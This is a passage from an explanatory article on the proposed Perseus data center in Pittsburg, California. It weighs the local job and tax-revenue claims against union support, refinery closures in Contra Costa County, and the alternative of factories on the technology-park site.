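Davis hopes mainly for indirect jobs. He thinks a data center could attract other businesses and improve the digital infrastructure for those already in Pittsburg. Some indirect work is almost certain, since someone has to guard the building and service the generators and cooling equipment. It is less clear why a technology company would move to Pittsburg to be near its servers, since AVAIO is marketing the site to customers in San Francisco and Silicon Valley, who could use it from their current offices.

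### The case for building

The building trades are Perseus's most committed local supporters, and their leader, Tim Sbranti, defended the project at the June meeting. The painters' union also lists Perseus among its coming work in IUPAT District Council 16's *Projects on the Horizon*.

Data centers have brought unions elsewhere a lot of work. They account for at least 40% of the hours worked by building trades members around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for one electricians' local in the Washington, D.C., area, union officials told Fortune (2026). Unions in several states say their apprentice classes have doubled in size.

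Opponents reply that few permanent jobs would remain after construction, a point ContraCosta.news listed among the comments at the June meeting. They are probably right, but that matters less to an electrician than to a resident looking for steady work nearby, because people in the trades make a career of moving from one project to the next. The work on Perseus is already late, however, since AVAIO planned to start building in 2025.

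Davis made an economic case for Perseus, which city manager Darin Gale's June message to residents did not. Davis wrote that Pittsburg "constantly" battled a lack of funding and doesn't generate sales and property taxes as other cities do. He added that the city's recent progress had made it less competitive for grants meant for struggling cities. He told Local News Matters that taxes on a data center are good for residents because residents don't have to pay them.

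The petition against Perseus asks for parks, small businesses, shops and restaurants on the site instead, Maxwell reported. Many people would rather live next to those, but parks cost a city money, and shops need someone willing to open them. Half the golf course is already going to sports fields.

A contract could settle some of the dispute over jobs. The AI Now Institute recommends that cities require data centers to hire full-time staff locally and directly, rather than through subcontractors. For construction, it recommends project labor agreements that commit the developer to using local union workers. These terms would address Alvarado's worry that the company would bring its staff from outside, but they wouldn't increase the number of permanent jobs.

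### When refineries close

Refinery closures make it harder for the building trades to turn down a data center. In the summer of 2020, Phillips 66 announced that its Rodeo refinery would stop processing petroleum and switch to biofuel, and within days Marathon announced that it would close its Martinez refinery. One person quoted in a story reposted by the Benicia Independent noted that the two were half of the county's refineries. The switch to biofuel hasn't made the remaining jobs secure. In September 2025, the Contra Costa Building and Construction Trades Council (2025) was asking state leaders to help preserve the 650 jobs at Rodeo.

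Refineries regularly bring in pipefitters, electricians and other trades for maintenance, so a closure takes work away from construction workers as well as refinery staff. A data center needs many of the same trades during construction, but it offers much less to a refinery operator who has lost a $50-an-hour job. Matching the 700 jobs that Marathon cut would take seven buildings like Perseus, at 100 jobs each. They would need about 640 MW, more than AVAIO has ever mentioned for its whole site. A data center would therefore solve very little of the problem that the unions and environmental groups in the county's refinery partnership set out to address.

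Data centers also do little for refinery towns' budgets unless they open there. Martinez gets no share of Pittsburg's city revenue, though the county and the fire district would collect some tax from Perseus. Chevron's settlement payments to Richmond, initially $50 million a year, are about 27 times Pittsburg's likely share of the property tax from Perseus. If the Richmond refinery closed, a data center of that size would replace very little of the lost revenue.

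Pittsburg has no refinery, but it has lost its steel mill and most of the mill's jobs. Its choice now is between data centers and factories for the second and third phases of the technology park. The city forecasts that manufacturing there would bring more than four times as many vehicle trips per square foot as Perseus. Some of those trips would be trucks, but many would be people going to work. Data centers would mean less traffic and probably more revenue, while factories would probably bring more of the jobs that the city says it wants. The council could ask for job and tax estimates for both before its moratorium expires.
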